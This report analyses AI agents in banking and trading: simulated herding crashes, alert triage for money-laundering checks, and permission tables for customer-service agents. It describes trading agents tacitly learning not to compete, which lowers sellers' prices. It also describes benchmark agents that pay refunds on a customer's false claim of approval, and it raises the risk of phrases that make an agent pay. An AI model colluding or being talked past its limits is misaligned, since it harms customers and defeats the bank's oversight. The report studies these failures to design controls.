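A rule that protects one firm can make a fall in market prices worse. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent a stop-loss that sold its shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. A limit that stopped the agent from trading without selling its shares caused no such collapse, so a firm should probably prefer that kind of limit.

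There are good reasons to doubt that real markets would behave like this. Investors differ in what they want, and a pension fund that plans to hold shares for twenty years needn't react to a headline. Naja and colleagues' four agents watched the same markets but followed different strategies, and the cryptocurrency that made the most money for one was the worst for two others. The simulated agents also sold their whole holding in one order, which a fund with decent execution software wouldn't do. Wang and Saxena tried several of these variations, and the table shows how often the fake headline still caused a fall of at least 5%.

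| Change to the simulation | 200 DeepSeek agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 100% |
| A mix of three language models | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, from day traders to long-term savers | 4% | 100% |
| Only half the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval of one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models barely helped. Varying the types of investor and the timing of trades helped a lot, but mostly by raising the number of agents needed to cause a crash. With 600 agents, the headline caused a crash in 97% of runs even when each agent kept its own schedule. Splitting each sale into smaller orders similarly protected the market from 200 agents but not from 400.

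The simulated share was thinly traded, and it took about 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents that the American broker Robinhood reported by September 2026, but the agents would all have to own the same share and react in the same way. Wang and Saxena found no study that measured how far a compromised language-model agent moves a market where other such agents trade. The market crashes of 2010 and 2013 involved older trading programs. Simulations suggest that herding by language-model agents is a plausible risk, but nobody yet knows how likely it is.

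### Agents that learn not to compete

Agents could also harm a market without causing a crash. Suppose two funds' agents both work out that a share selling at £5 is worth £5.20. If both buy quickly, the price soon reaches £5.20 and neither makes much. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and both make more. An agent that learns by trial and error may find that buying slowly is more profitable, as long as the other agent does the same. The result resembles collusion, even though the agents haven't communicated and nobody has told them to cooperate. The people who sell to them get a lower price than they would if the agents competed.

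Wang and Saxena cite research in which language-model agents set prices above competitive levels without being told to collude. They note that earlier work found similar results for pricing and trading agents that learn by trial and error. These findings don't show that agents collude in today's share markets, where thousands of other traders could spot the same bargain and buy it.

If it did happen, the overseer at each fund would see only a patient agent making steady profits within its limits. Someone would have to compare the trades of several firms to notice the pattern. An exchange or a regulator could do this, but competitors can't easily do it themselves, since sharing their trading plans could be illegal collusion too.

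### Circuit breakers for the whole market

At a central bankers' conference in June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents which respond the same way to the same triggers could make prices swing more when markets are already under stress (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes.

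She is clearly right about share orders, because a fund couldn't hire enough people to approve each one. Her argument doesn't rule out human approval of a few large investment decisions, which a fund could easily afford. But even perfect review at every fund wouldn't solve the problem of 100 funds making the same reasonable sale, because the danger comes from the combined size of the sales.

Breeden suggested that central banks study several responses. One is a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another is to include public goals, such as stable markets, in agents' objectives. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also said that trading firms still use autonomous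 AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

One objection is that exchanges already have circuit breakers. American exchanges halt trading in all shares if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. They also pause trading in a single large company's shares if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. Wang and Saxena's version of this pause used a band of 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes.

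The pause didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the band moved down with it. In the larger crash, the pause did start and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The automatic halts and hard loss limits described earlier, which each firm would run in its own system, worked better. They reduced the fall to 9.2%, the same as without any agents. An index-wide halt wouldn't have helped, because a crash in one company's shares hardly moves the index.

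These results favour firm-level controls over a new market-wide breaker, but they assume that every firm installs the controls. A breaker at the exchange would also cover firms that don't, but it would stop everyone, including investors who need to sell and banks that need to hedge. A price-based breaker also can't distinguish a mistake by a thousand agents from a fair reaction to terrible news.

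A more selective breaker could pause only the agents' orders, but the exchange would need to know which orders came from agents. European rules already require a firm to know which algorithm is behind each of its orders, so firms could pass this on to the exchange as a label. The label would have to cover trades that an agent chose and a person entered by hand, or the breaker would let them through.

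## Compliance: sorting many alerts when a missed case stays hidden

When a trading agent sells too many shares, the price moves and somebody notices, but nothing visible happens when Aldermere's compliance agent wrongly closes an alert about a café owner's cash deposits. The owner has no reason to complain, and the bank's records show a finished case. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, interviewed 63 people from banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. One of them contrasted laundering with fraud, where the victim rings the bank, and said that "launderers don't leave a calling card". The bank therefore has to look for its agent's mistakes, and the better it can find them, the more freely the agent should be allowed to close alerts.

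### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the café owner pays in cash on six days in a fortnight, each time slightly less than the reporting limit, and the bank's monitoring software creates an alert. These are the steps that can follow:

| Step | Who takes it | Does it commit the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the account history, company registers, sanctions lists and news | Agent | No, it only reads data |
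| Draft a finding and recommend what to do | Agent | No, it is only a draft |
| Close the alert | Agent or staff | Yes, the bank treats the deposits as innocent and stops looking |
| Escalate the alert to an investigator | Agent or staff | No, the investigator can still close it |
| Suspend the customer's account | Staff | Yes, the customer can't pay her bills |
| Report the customer to the authorities | Staff | Yes, and the authorities may already have acted before the bank can correct a mistake |

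Redhead describes how large banks staff this work. New graduates in offshore locations often handle the first two levels of review, confirming alerts or deciding whether they deserve a closer look. Specialists, many of them former police or military investigators, handle the third. If a case still looks suspicious, the bank sends a report to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes reports on to the police and other agencies. An agent that gathers evidence and drafts findings mostly does the work of the first two levels.

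According to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), most payment firms check transactions afterwards because checking them beforehand would hold up legitimate payments. The money has therefore usually gone by the time an alert is reviewed, so wrongly closing the alert does most of its harm later, when the same customer makes further payments that nobody questions.

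The bank is responsible for the reports it files and for any it should have filed but didn't. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation places the duty to monitor customers on the "obliged entity", here the bank, according to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Buying the agent from a supplier doesn't transfer that duty. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also places a personal duty on the officer who handles a firm's reports, and failing to report a suspicion can be a crime.

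Regulators punish banks for poor monitoring. Redhead cites an analysis in which monitoring and reporting failures accounted for 22% of regulatory fines in America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region between 2015 and 2020. Reporting too much is less risky for a bank than reporting too little, so some banks report defensively.

### Ten missed cases among 8,560 closed alerts

In this invented example, a bank gets 10,000 alerts, of which 95% are false. Its agent closes 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 2% of the real cases. It passes the rest to staff.

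| | False alerts | Real cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by the agent | 8,550 | 10 | 8,560 |
| Passed to staff | 950 | 490 | 1,440 |
| All alerts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The agent is very useful here. At 20 minutes an alert, staff would need 3,333 hours to read all 10,000 but only 480 to read the 1,440. About a third of the alerts they read are real, up from one in twenty, which should also help them stay attentive.

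To find out what the agent missed, the bank takes a random sample of the closed alerts. If it draws n of the N closed alerts, and m of the N are real cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one real case is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^m

For a sample of 300, the chance of including at least one real case is 1 − (1 − 300/8,560)^10, or about 30%. The reviewer also has to recognise the case. If she catches 60% of the agent's errors, as the earlier calculation for compliance alerts assumed, the chance that she finds at least one falls to about 19%. For a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one real case, the bank would need to draw about 2,200 files, which would take more than 700 hours to read.

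A sample with no missed cases is also weak evidence that the agent works well. Suppose an update makes the agent wrongly close 10% of the real cases, five times as many as before. The closed alerts now include 50 real cases, but a sample of 300 would still contain none of them 17% of the time.

### Where the 95% comes from

The often-quoted claim that 95% of alerts are false has weak support. Sudan's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* appears to credit the figure to Global Investigations Review, an online legal journal. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* attributes "90 to 95 percent" to a report by the accounting firm PwC. Neither article is an independent source, because Sudan works for a technology company and Furst wrote for a software vendor's blog.

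Redhead's paper is the better source. He puts the rate at roughly 70% to 95%, and most of his interviewees estimated 80% to 90%. But the published figures he cites come from consultancies, and one source is a 2010 PwC paper that may be the one Furst had in mind. He also says that 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities. The share varies by business. In one consultancy's survey, it was 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

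The differences matter for sampling. With the same agent and the same 10,000 alerts, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains a missed case depends heavily on how many alerts are false:

| Share of alerts that are false | Real cases the agent closes | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 82% |
| 95% | 10 | 30% |
| 99% | 2 | 7% |

A bank should therefore use its own rate, calculated separately for each line of business. That rate is still flawed, because the industry counts an alert as false when an investigator decides that it is neither unusual nor suspicious. If tired investigators wrongly close 100 real cases out of 10,000 alerts, the false-positive rate rises by one percentage point, and the increase looks like the monitoring software's fault. An agent that learns from those decisions, or is graded against them, can come to miss the same kinds of cases.

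The example assumes 500 real cases, but in practice that count is uncertain too. A report records a suspicion, and the police rarely tell the bank whether the suspicion was correct. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that only about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate value for an investigation.

### Better places to look than a random sample

Since a random sample mostly turns up innocent customers, a bank can search where missed cases are more likely. Suppose the agent gives each alert a risk score and closes those below a threshold, and that the 1,000 closed alerts just below it contain six of the ten missed cases. A random sample of 300 from this group has an 88% chance of containing at least one missed case, compared with 30% for a sample of the same size from all closed alerts.

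This method fails when the agent is confidently wrong. If the agent opened the accounts of a bigger café with almost the same name, the deposits would look well explained and the alert would get a low score. The bank should therefore choose part of the sample at random. With 200 files from just below the threshold and 100 chosen at random from the rest, the sample still has about a 75% chance of including a missed case.

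A bank can also choose files where a mistake would do more harm, such as those on large transfers abroad or companies whose owners are hard to identify, even if mistakes are no more likely there. The draft guidelines that CMS summarises also call for closer scrutiny of high-risk customers.

The bank can also test the agent on old cases that investigators have already reported to the authorities. An agent that misses 2% of real cases would wrongly close about four out of 200, and would have only about a 2% chance of getting all 200 right. Because the bank knows the answers, staff only have to read the cases the agent got wrong. The bank should hide anything that appeared after the original alert from the agent, which may otherwise find a news story about the customer's arrest.

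Under the draft guidelines, firms should use past escalations and reports when they review their monitoring, and should validate any material change. A bank should also rerun the old cases on a schedule because, as Han points out, a language model's supplier can update it even when the bank changes nothing.

Old cases contain only the kinds of laundering that somebody once caught. To find other kinds, a bank needs information that doesn't come from its alerts. If a cashier reports a customer whose alerts the agent has closed three times, or the police ask about him, somebody should reopen those alerts. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of suspicions raised by front-office staff end in a report, so these suspicions are a good check on the agent. The bank should also test payments just below the limits in its monitoring rules, since the agent reviews only payments that the software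 flags.

### Different gates for closing and escalating

Han's table of authority levels groups "close or escalate" as a single entry for what compliance agents can do with approval, but the two actions should have different approval gates. If an agent escalates an innocent customer, an investigator spends about 20 minutes reading the case, closing it and recording that the agent was wrong, so the bank learns how often this happens without extra work. But closing a real case ends the process that could have revealed the mistake.

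The agent can therefore escalate alerts without anyone's approval. Whether a person should approve every closure depends on how often the agent closes a real case. In the new example, one closed alert in 856 is a mistake. With the earlier figures of $5,000 for a missed case and a catch rate of 60%, a review saves about $3.50 on average and costs $20. The earlier bank's reviews saved $60 each because its agent was wrong about one alert in 50. Among the closed alerts just below the threshold, six in 1,000 are mistakes, so a review saves $18, almost as much as it costs.

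Having staff approve every closure would pay for itself only if a missed case cost more than about $28,500. Some cases, such as terrorist financing, do far more harm than that, and a bank can require approval for the types of alert where they are likely. The calculation also assumes a 2% miss rate. Until a bank has measured its agent's actual rate, it should have the agent recommend closures and leave the decision to staff.

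Similarly, the draft guidelines let firms close alerts automatically only when automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk, according to CMS. But if the agent does the analysis, this condition won't catch its mistakes. The café owner's alert would meet it, because the agent treated the larger café's income as an explanation for the deposits.

Ordinary software can supply some independent checks. Before it lets the agent close an alert, it can require that:

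- the company number in the case note matches the one in the customer's file
- every required search has run and returned an answer
- the customer isn't in a high-risk category
- the figures in the note match the bank's own records.

If any check fails, the alert goes to a person. These checks cost almost nothing per alert, and the first would have caught the café mistake. But they can't show whether the café's customers really spent that much on coffee.

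Having the agent escalate more alerts can cost more than it saves. Suppose a more cautious setting cuts missed cases from ten to five, but the agent then closes only half of the false alerts. Staff would have to read about 3,800 more alerts, at a cost of about $76,000, or $15,200 for each extra case caught. That is too much if a missed case costs $5,000, and the extra reading could make staff miss more of the other 490 cases.

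Escalation can also harm customers if it leads to a frozen account. The Electronic Money Association complains that the draft guidelines allow firms to suspend transactions "temporarily" while waiting for documents, without saying for how long. If a person has to approve every suspension, the agent can still escalate freely.

A person should also decide whether to send a report to the authorities, although an agent can draft it. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system in which several agents plan the report, identify the type of crime, search outside sources and check the text. The system's developers claim that it is faster and more accurate than traditional methods, but this is their own assessment. The paper also warns that language models invent facts and give poor explanations for their output. An invented fact in such a report could start a police inquiry into an innocent person,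 so the investigator should check each claim against its source before signing.

### What the evidence file must contain

A supervisor's examiner may ask two years later why the bank closed the café owner's alert. The agent's polished summary won't answer that question, because it would read the same whether or not the agent had opened the right company's accounts. To reconstruct the decision, the examiner needs a file like this:

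| What the bank keeps | In the café owner's case | What the examiner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The alert and the rule that produced it | Six cash deposits, with dates and amounts | Why the bank looked at him |
| Every search, including those that found nothing | The company number the agent looked up, and the time | Whether the agent searched for the right company |
| The results as they were that day | A copy of the accounts and news articles | What the agent knew |
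| The finding, with a source for each claim | "Income explains the deposits", with a link to the accounts | Which fact decided the case |
| Doubts and missing evidence | No till receipts, confidence 0.9 | Whether the agent should have escalated |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and bank policy | The settings in force that day | Whether something has changed since |
| Any human decision | The reviewer's name, reasons, changes and time spent | Whether somebody checked properly |

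Two papers describe alert-sorting agents that use parts of this design. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) pairs each recommendation on a money-laundering alert with a short list of cited evidence and a statement of uncertainty. It also uses counterfactual checks, which generally involve changing a fact in the file, such as the café's income, to see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

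*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for handling cybersecurity alerts. A language model plans the searches and proposes a verdict, while ordinary software runs the searches and records the results in a ledger. The verdict must cite ledger entries and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The design keeps review separate from the original reasoning because, in the paper's tests, review within the same reasoning did more harm than good. For the same reason, a compliance agent is probably a poor second reviewer of its own notes.

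The ledger keeps only the fields the investigation needs. A bank should also store the full search results, because the software may drop a field that would have exposed a mistake.

Han explains why a bank can't just run the agent again. Fixing the version of a supplier's model doesn't preserve everything around it, such as the answers that outside databases gave that day. A rerun may also reach the same result without showing why the agent reached it. He defines the *verifiability gap* as:

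Gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The formula is conceptual, and a bank can't measure it precisely. But a bank can test the gap by giving an old file to an investigator who has never seen the case and asking her to explain the decision from the file alone. This test matters most for closed alerts, because an investigator has already reviewed the escalated ones.

There is some dispute over how much a bank must understand about the agent. According to the Electronic Money Association, whose members include PayPal and Revolut, the draft guidelines don't require firms to understand a model's inner workings in full. The association wants confirmation that firms can satisfy the rules without access to source code or training data, as long as they can explain what the tool does, its main assumptions and its limits, and can challenge its results. This seems reasonable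 for a single alert, since the examiner needs the company number far more than the model's parameters. But to show that the agent works overall, a bank also needs test results.

### What banks and supervisors report

The strongest recent result comes from fraud detection. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. Fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier.

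This approval gate is efficient because one decision covers every payment the rule applies to. But the losses could have fallen partly for other reasons. And the bank has a big advantage over a team that looks for money laundering, because customers tell the bank when it has missed a fraud. Lloyds's agents, which also help staff with card fraud, have the same advantage.

There is less published evidence on money laundering. The Financial Stability Board says that some medium and large institutions save significant time by using generative AI in their investigations, but it gives no figures. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* presents its results as a way to help investigators make better decisions while they remain accountable for the outcome. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* repeats a claim by Google Cloud that HSBC cut its alerts by more than 60% while finding two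 to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity. Both companies sell such technology, and the claim concerns the software that creates alerts, so it is weak evidence about agents that close them. None of these sources reports how many real laundering cases an agent closed by mistake.

Supervisors have seen automated compliance tools go wrong. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for banks in the EU, keeps a database of serious failures in controls against money laundering. More than half of the reported failures involved improper use of compliance technology, according to the EBA's *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025). The *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) says more cautiously that such use was at least partly to blame. It cites a lack of expertise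 within firms, weak oversight, and off-the-shelf products that don't suit the firm. According to *EBA*, a summary of the findings by the consultancy Synpulse, almost half of national authorities saw a significant risk in automated tools that nobody monitored properly.

Nearly every bank uses some compliance technology, and the database contains only failures, not cases where the same tools worked, so these findings don't show that automation causes more failures than manual work. The data also end in December 2024, before most banks had agents. But the EBA also warns that many firms buy from the same few suppliers. If one supplier's agent overlooks a particular laundering method, criminals can use that method at every bank that bought the agent.

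### How much human watching is enough

In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* (May 2026), Alain Otaegui of the EBA said that the technology already exists to fully automate compliance tasks such as checking customers' identities, but that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". His EBA colleague Ruta Merkeviciute wanted people to check results at several points in a long chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

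These were remarks in an interview, not a rule, and the EBA's mandate on money laundering was due to pass to a new EU authority, AMLA, on 31 December 2025. AMLA published draft guidelines in its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026), and the final version is due in the last quarter of 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*, AMLA expects effective human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate". Thailand's central bank is more specific. It requires human participation or oversight whenever AI is used to approve new accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers, according to Kang (2026), *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*.

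The main argument against relying on people is that they already miss a lot. A former investigator told Redhead that first-level work was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers focused on volume. Redhead adds that the work becomes formulaic, staff grow less sensitive to risk, and many leave. The experiments on tired and overloaded reviewers also support this argument. The Financial Stability Board lists as a common misconception about AI the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight.

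The invented example can show when an agent would do better. Suppose that staff who read all 10,000 alerts miss 10% of the real cases, or 50. With the agent, the total number missed is:

10 + 490 × m

Here m is the share of escalated real cases that staff miss. If m stays at 10%, the bank now misses 59 cases, more than before. If the lighter load lowers m to 5%, it misses about 35. With the agent, the bank misses fewer cases than before once m falls below about 8%.

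Whether m falls depends largely on how the bank uses the time it saves. If it cuts its compliance staff in proportion to the drop in alerts, each investigator will have as many to read as before and may be just as tired. Such cuts are a real possibility. The Business Times reports that HSBC is looking into cutting about 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices.

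Merkeviciute's advice to check at several points fits the café case, where the decisive mistake came early in the agent's search. But if a person had to approve every search, the overload would return. Software can compare company numbers at each step, which leaves people free to judge the doubtful cases and look for missed ones. The agent in the example saves 2,853 hours, and a tenth of that time would be enough to reread 10% of the closed alerts. Even if the bank chose those alerts at random, the chance that they included a missed case would rise from 30% to 65%.

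## Customer service: permissions for the agent and handover to staff

A compliance agent's mistake can stay hidden for months, but a customer reads the service agent's answer within seconds. Customers therefore catch some of the agent's errors without staff having to check, though only those they can recognise and are willing to argue about. If Aldermere's agent says it can find only one overdraft fee when there were two, the customer can open her statement and object. But if it tells her she has 90 days to claim a refund when the limit is 30, she will probably believe it and miss the deadline.

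### One conversation with three requests

Suppose the customer who paid the £25 fee twice also mentions that she has moved house and wants to close an old savings account she shares with her brother. The agent goes through five steps:

1. It identifies her. Her login to the app is enough for the agent to discuss her account, but somebody else could be holding her unlocked phone.
2. It works out what she wants. She has several accounts, so it needs to be sure which one she means.
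3. It looks up the bank's policies on duplicate fees, address changes and joint accounts.
4. It replies.
5. It acts, by paying the refund, changing the address and closing the account.

Any of these steps can go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures in customer service as wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. But only the fifth step changes the bank's records. Similarly, only some of the tools in τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of test tasks in which agents serve simulated customers, can change records. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, counts seven of the 15 tools in the retail tasks and six of the 13 in the airline tasks.

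A bank can save a lot of staff time by requiring approval for specific actions rather than whole conversations. The bigger invented bank has 1,000 conversations an hour and would need 50 people to review them all. If one conversation in twenty includes an action that needs consent, and each takes three minutes to check, two or three people are enough. In this conversation, the agent can pay the £25 without asking anyone, but the closure has to wait for a member of staff and for the brother.

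### Air Canada's chatbot

A reply that nobody approves can cost the company money, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for more than C$1,600 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline wouldn't pay it.

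Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

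The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, so it's unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. But Rivers's reasoning would cover an agent too, because he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

To prevent this, a bank could make the agent quote the current policy whenever it states a deadline or an amount, and have ordinary software compare the numbers in the reply with the policy text. This would be cheaper than having staff approve every reply, because they would only have to check the policy text when it changes. The software won't catch an answer that accurately quotes the policy for the wrong product, so staff still need to read a sample of conversations.

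### What Aldermere's agent may do

This permission table for Aldermere's agent uses the four authority levels. The amounts are invented.

| Action | Proof of identity | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee, rule or deadline | None | Answer autonomously from the current policy text |
| Show a balance or recent payments | App login | Act autonomously |
| Freeze a lost card | App login | Act autonomously |
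| Refund a fee of up to £50 | App login | Act autonomously if software confirms the error, up to £100 per customer a year |
| Refund between £50 and £500 | App login | Prepare the refund and wait for approval |
| Change an address | App login and a code sent to the customer's registered phone | Act autonomously, but software blocks new cards to that address for a week |
| Close an account | The same, from every owner | Prepare the closure and wait for approval |
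| Handle a formal complaint or a refund above £500 | App login | Recommend an answer to staff |
| Change its own limits, skip an identity check, lift a fraud block or promise an exception to policy | Not applicable | Never |

The £50 ceiling is below the break-even point of about $95 from the earlier refund calculation. Without the yearly limit, a customer could ask for £50 every week. The bank also needs a limit on total refunds per hour, in case thousands of people discover a phrase that makes the agent pay.

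Some rows depend on more than the amount of money involved. An address change costs the bank nothing, but a thief who makes one can have a new card sent to his own house, so it needs a stronger identity check than a £25 refund. The agent should be able to freeze a card without approval, because waiting gives a thief time to spend, while a mistaken freeze is a nuisance that the bank can undo in a minute.

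Most of the last row is easy to enforce because the bank can leave those functions out of the agent's tools. Promises are harder to prevent because the agent can make them in text, without using a tool. Software can look for phrases such as "we'll make an exception", but it will miss some promises.

In the refund row, software confirms the error because agents can believe customers too readily. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated banking conversations. In one, the agent files a dispute over some payments, and the system reports that it is still under review. When the customer then claims that the bank has approved everything and asks for the money, many agents pay. This kind of misplaced trust accounted for about 4% of the failures.

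The same rule should apply to approvals. In *Bank-World* (2026), another set of simulated banking tasks, a manager grants or refuses requests through an approval queue, and the agent must verify approval before it acts. One refund task also requires an instruction from the account's co-owner, which is missing, so the agent has to ask another department for it. At Aldermere, the agent should act only if the approval is in the queue, even if a customer writes "your colleague already approved this".

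Even a well-enforced table can't prevent mistakes that involve several actions. In another of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer asks to dispute a payment and to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead handle the requests in the order she made them, and she would lose the increase even if the table permitted both actions. In a third task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it.

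### Whether the agent succeeds every time

Before a bank gives an agent these permissions, it needs to know how often the agent gets a task right and whether it does so consistently. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k for this. It is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k separate attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

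pass^k = p^k

If eight customers bring the same problem to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the agent has a 57% chance of failing at least one of them (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57).

To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds at a task in six of eight runs, its pass^4 for that task is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21%. The testers average pass^4 over all the tasks.

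The average success rate alone can mislead a bank. One agent might always complete half of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both average 50%, but pass^8 is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. The bank could use the first agent safely by giving it only the tasks it can do, but would need checks on any task it gave the second.

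Agents have improved a lot since the first tests. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Errors in the test caused some of the early failures. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Sierra, which made the test, corrected tasks in its 2026 version, τ³-bench, and reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in a single attempt.

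The banking tasks that Shi and colleagues added in March 2026 are harder. The agent has to find the rules, and even some of its own tools, in 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of those documents and nine or ten tool calls, and the agent passes only if the bank's records end up exactly right. The best agent passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks in one attempt. Giving the agents the right documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so agents often misapplied the rules even when they had them.

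By May the best score was 37.4%, according to Barres, who helped develop the test. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones. It also doesn't report pass^k, so its scores don't show whether the leading agents have become more consistent.

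The March results do include pass^k. The most consistent agent passed 24.7% of tasks in one attempt and had a pass^4 of 13.4%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^4 would have been 0.247^4, or about 0.4%. The agent must therefore have passed some tasks reliably and others rarely, which helps a bank that can identify which tasks are reliable.

Simulated customers may make all these scores too high or too low. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for real people. Shi and colleagues had two people check 194 of the simulated conversations and found that the customer made a serious error in only four. But a simulated customer can follow its script and still be unlike a real one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't reproduce the slang, poor grammar and uneven knowledge of real customers. A bank should test its agent on its own past conversations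 before relying on any public score.

### When and how the agent hands over

An agent that fails many of the harder tasks can still be useful if it passes them to staff in time. Five triggers cover most of the cases where it should:

- **The customer asks for a person.** A button in the chat works better than leaving the agent to interpret the request, and the agent shouldn't try to change her mind.
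- **She shows signs of distress or vulnerability,** for example by mentioning a death, a lost job or a partner who controls her money.
- **The agent has low confidence,** perhaps because two policies conflict.
- **The agent fails repeatedly.** Software can count failed identity checks, tool errors and the number of times the customer has rephrased the same question.
- **She makes a legal complaint.** A deadline may start to run, and a careless reply could become evidence.

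Low confidence is probably the least reliable trigger, because it works only if the agent detects that it might be wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assume that she means credit cards, although other accounts have referral bonuses too. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions like this one accounted for about 23% of failures. An agent that misses the ambiguity will report high confidence, so the bank also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's reported confidence.

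The member of staff who takes over should receive:

- the customer's name and the identity checks she has passed
- her request in her own words
- what the agent looked up
- what it told her or promised her
- which actions it has completed and which are pending
- the reason for the handover.

The staff member should also be able to open the full conversation, because a summary can repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Without this information, the customer has to start again, which wastes several minutes for both her and the bank. This is hardest on someone who has just had to explain that her husband has died.

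Even when the agent hands over a complete file, the customer has to wait if no staff member is free to read it. If the bigger bank's agent passes on 10% of its 1,000 conversations an hour and staff need ten minutes for each, the bank needs 17 people. With only 15, who can handle 90 cases an hour, the queue grows by ten an hour, and after eight hours a new customer waits 53 minutes. If the app breaks and the agent passes on 150 cases an hour to the same 15 people, the wait reaches two hours by the end of the third hour.

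Such surges are likely, because an agent's errors often come in bursts. The bank can reduce the harm by offering to call customers back at a set time, keeping their conversations open and freezing lost cards immediately. It shouldn't raise the agent's refund limit to clear the queue, because that would loosen a check when something has already gone wrong.

A handover also fails if staff have no authority to fix the problem. Moffatt exchanged emails with Air Canada staff for months. One admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of paying the refund.

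### Staff cuts at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot for customers' calls. The bank claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, as Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, union members reported that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

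The union took the dispute to Australia's employment tribunal, and the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs "were not redundant". It apologised and let the affected staff stay, move to another job or leave with a payment.

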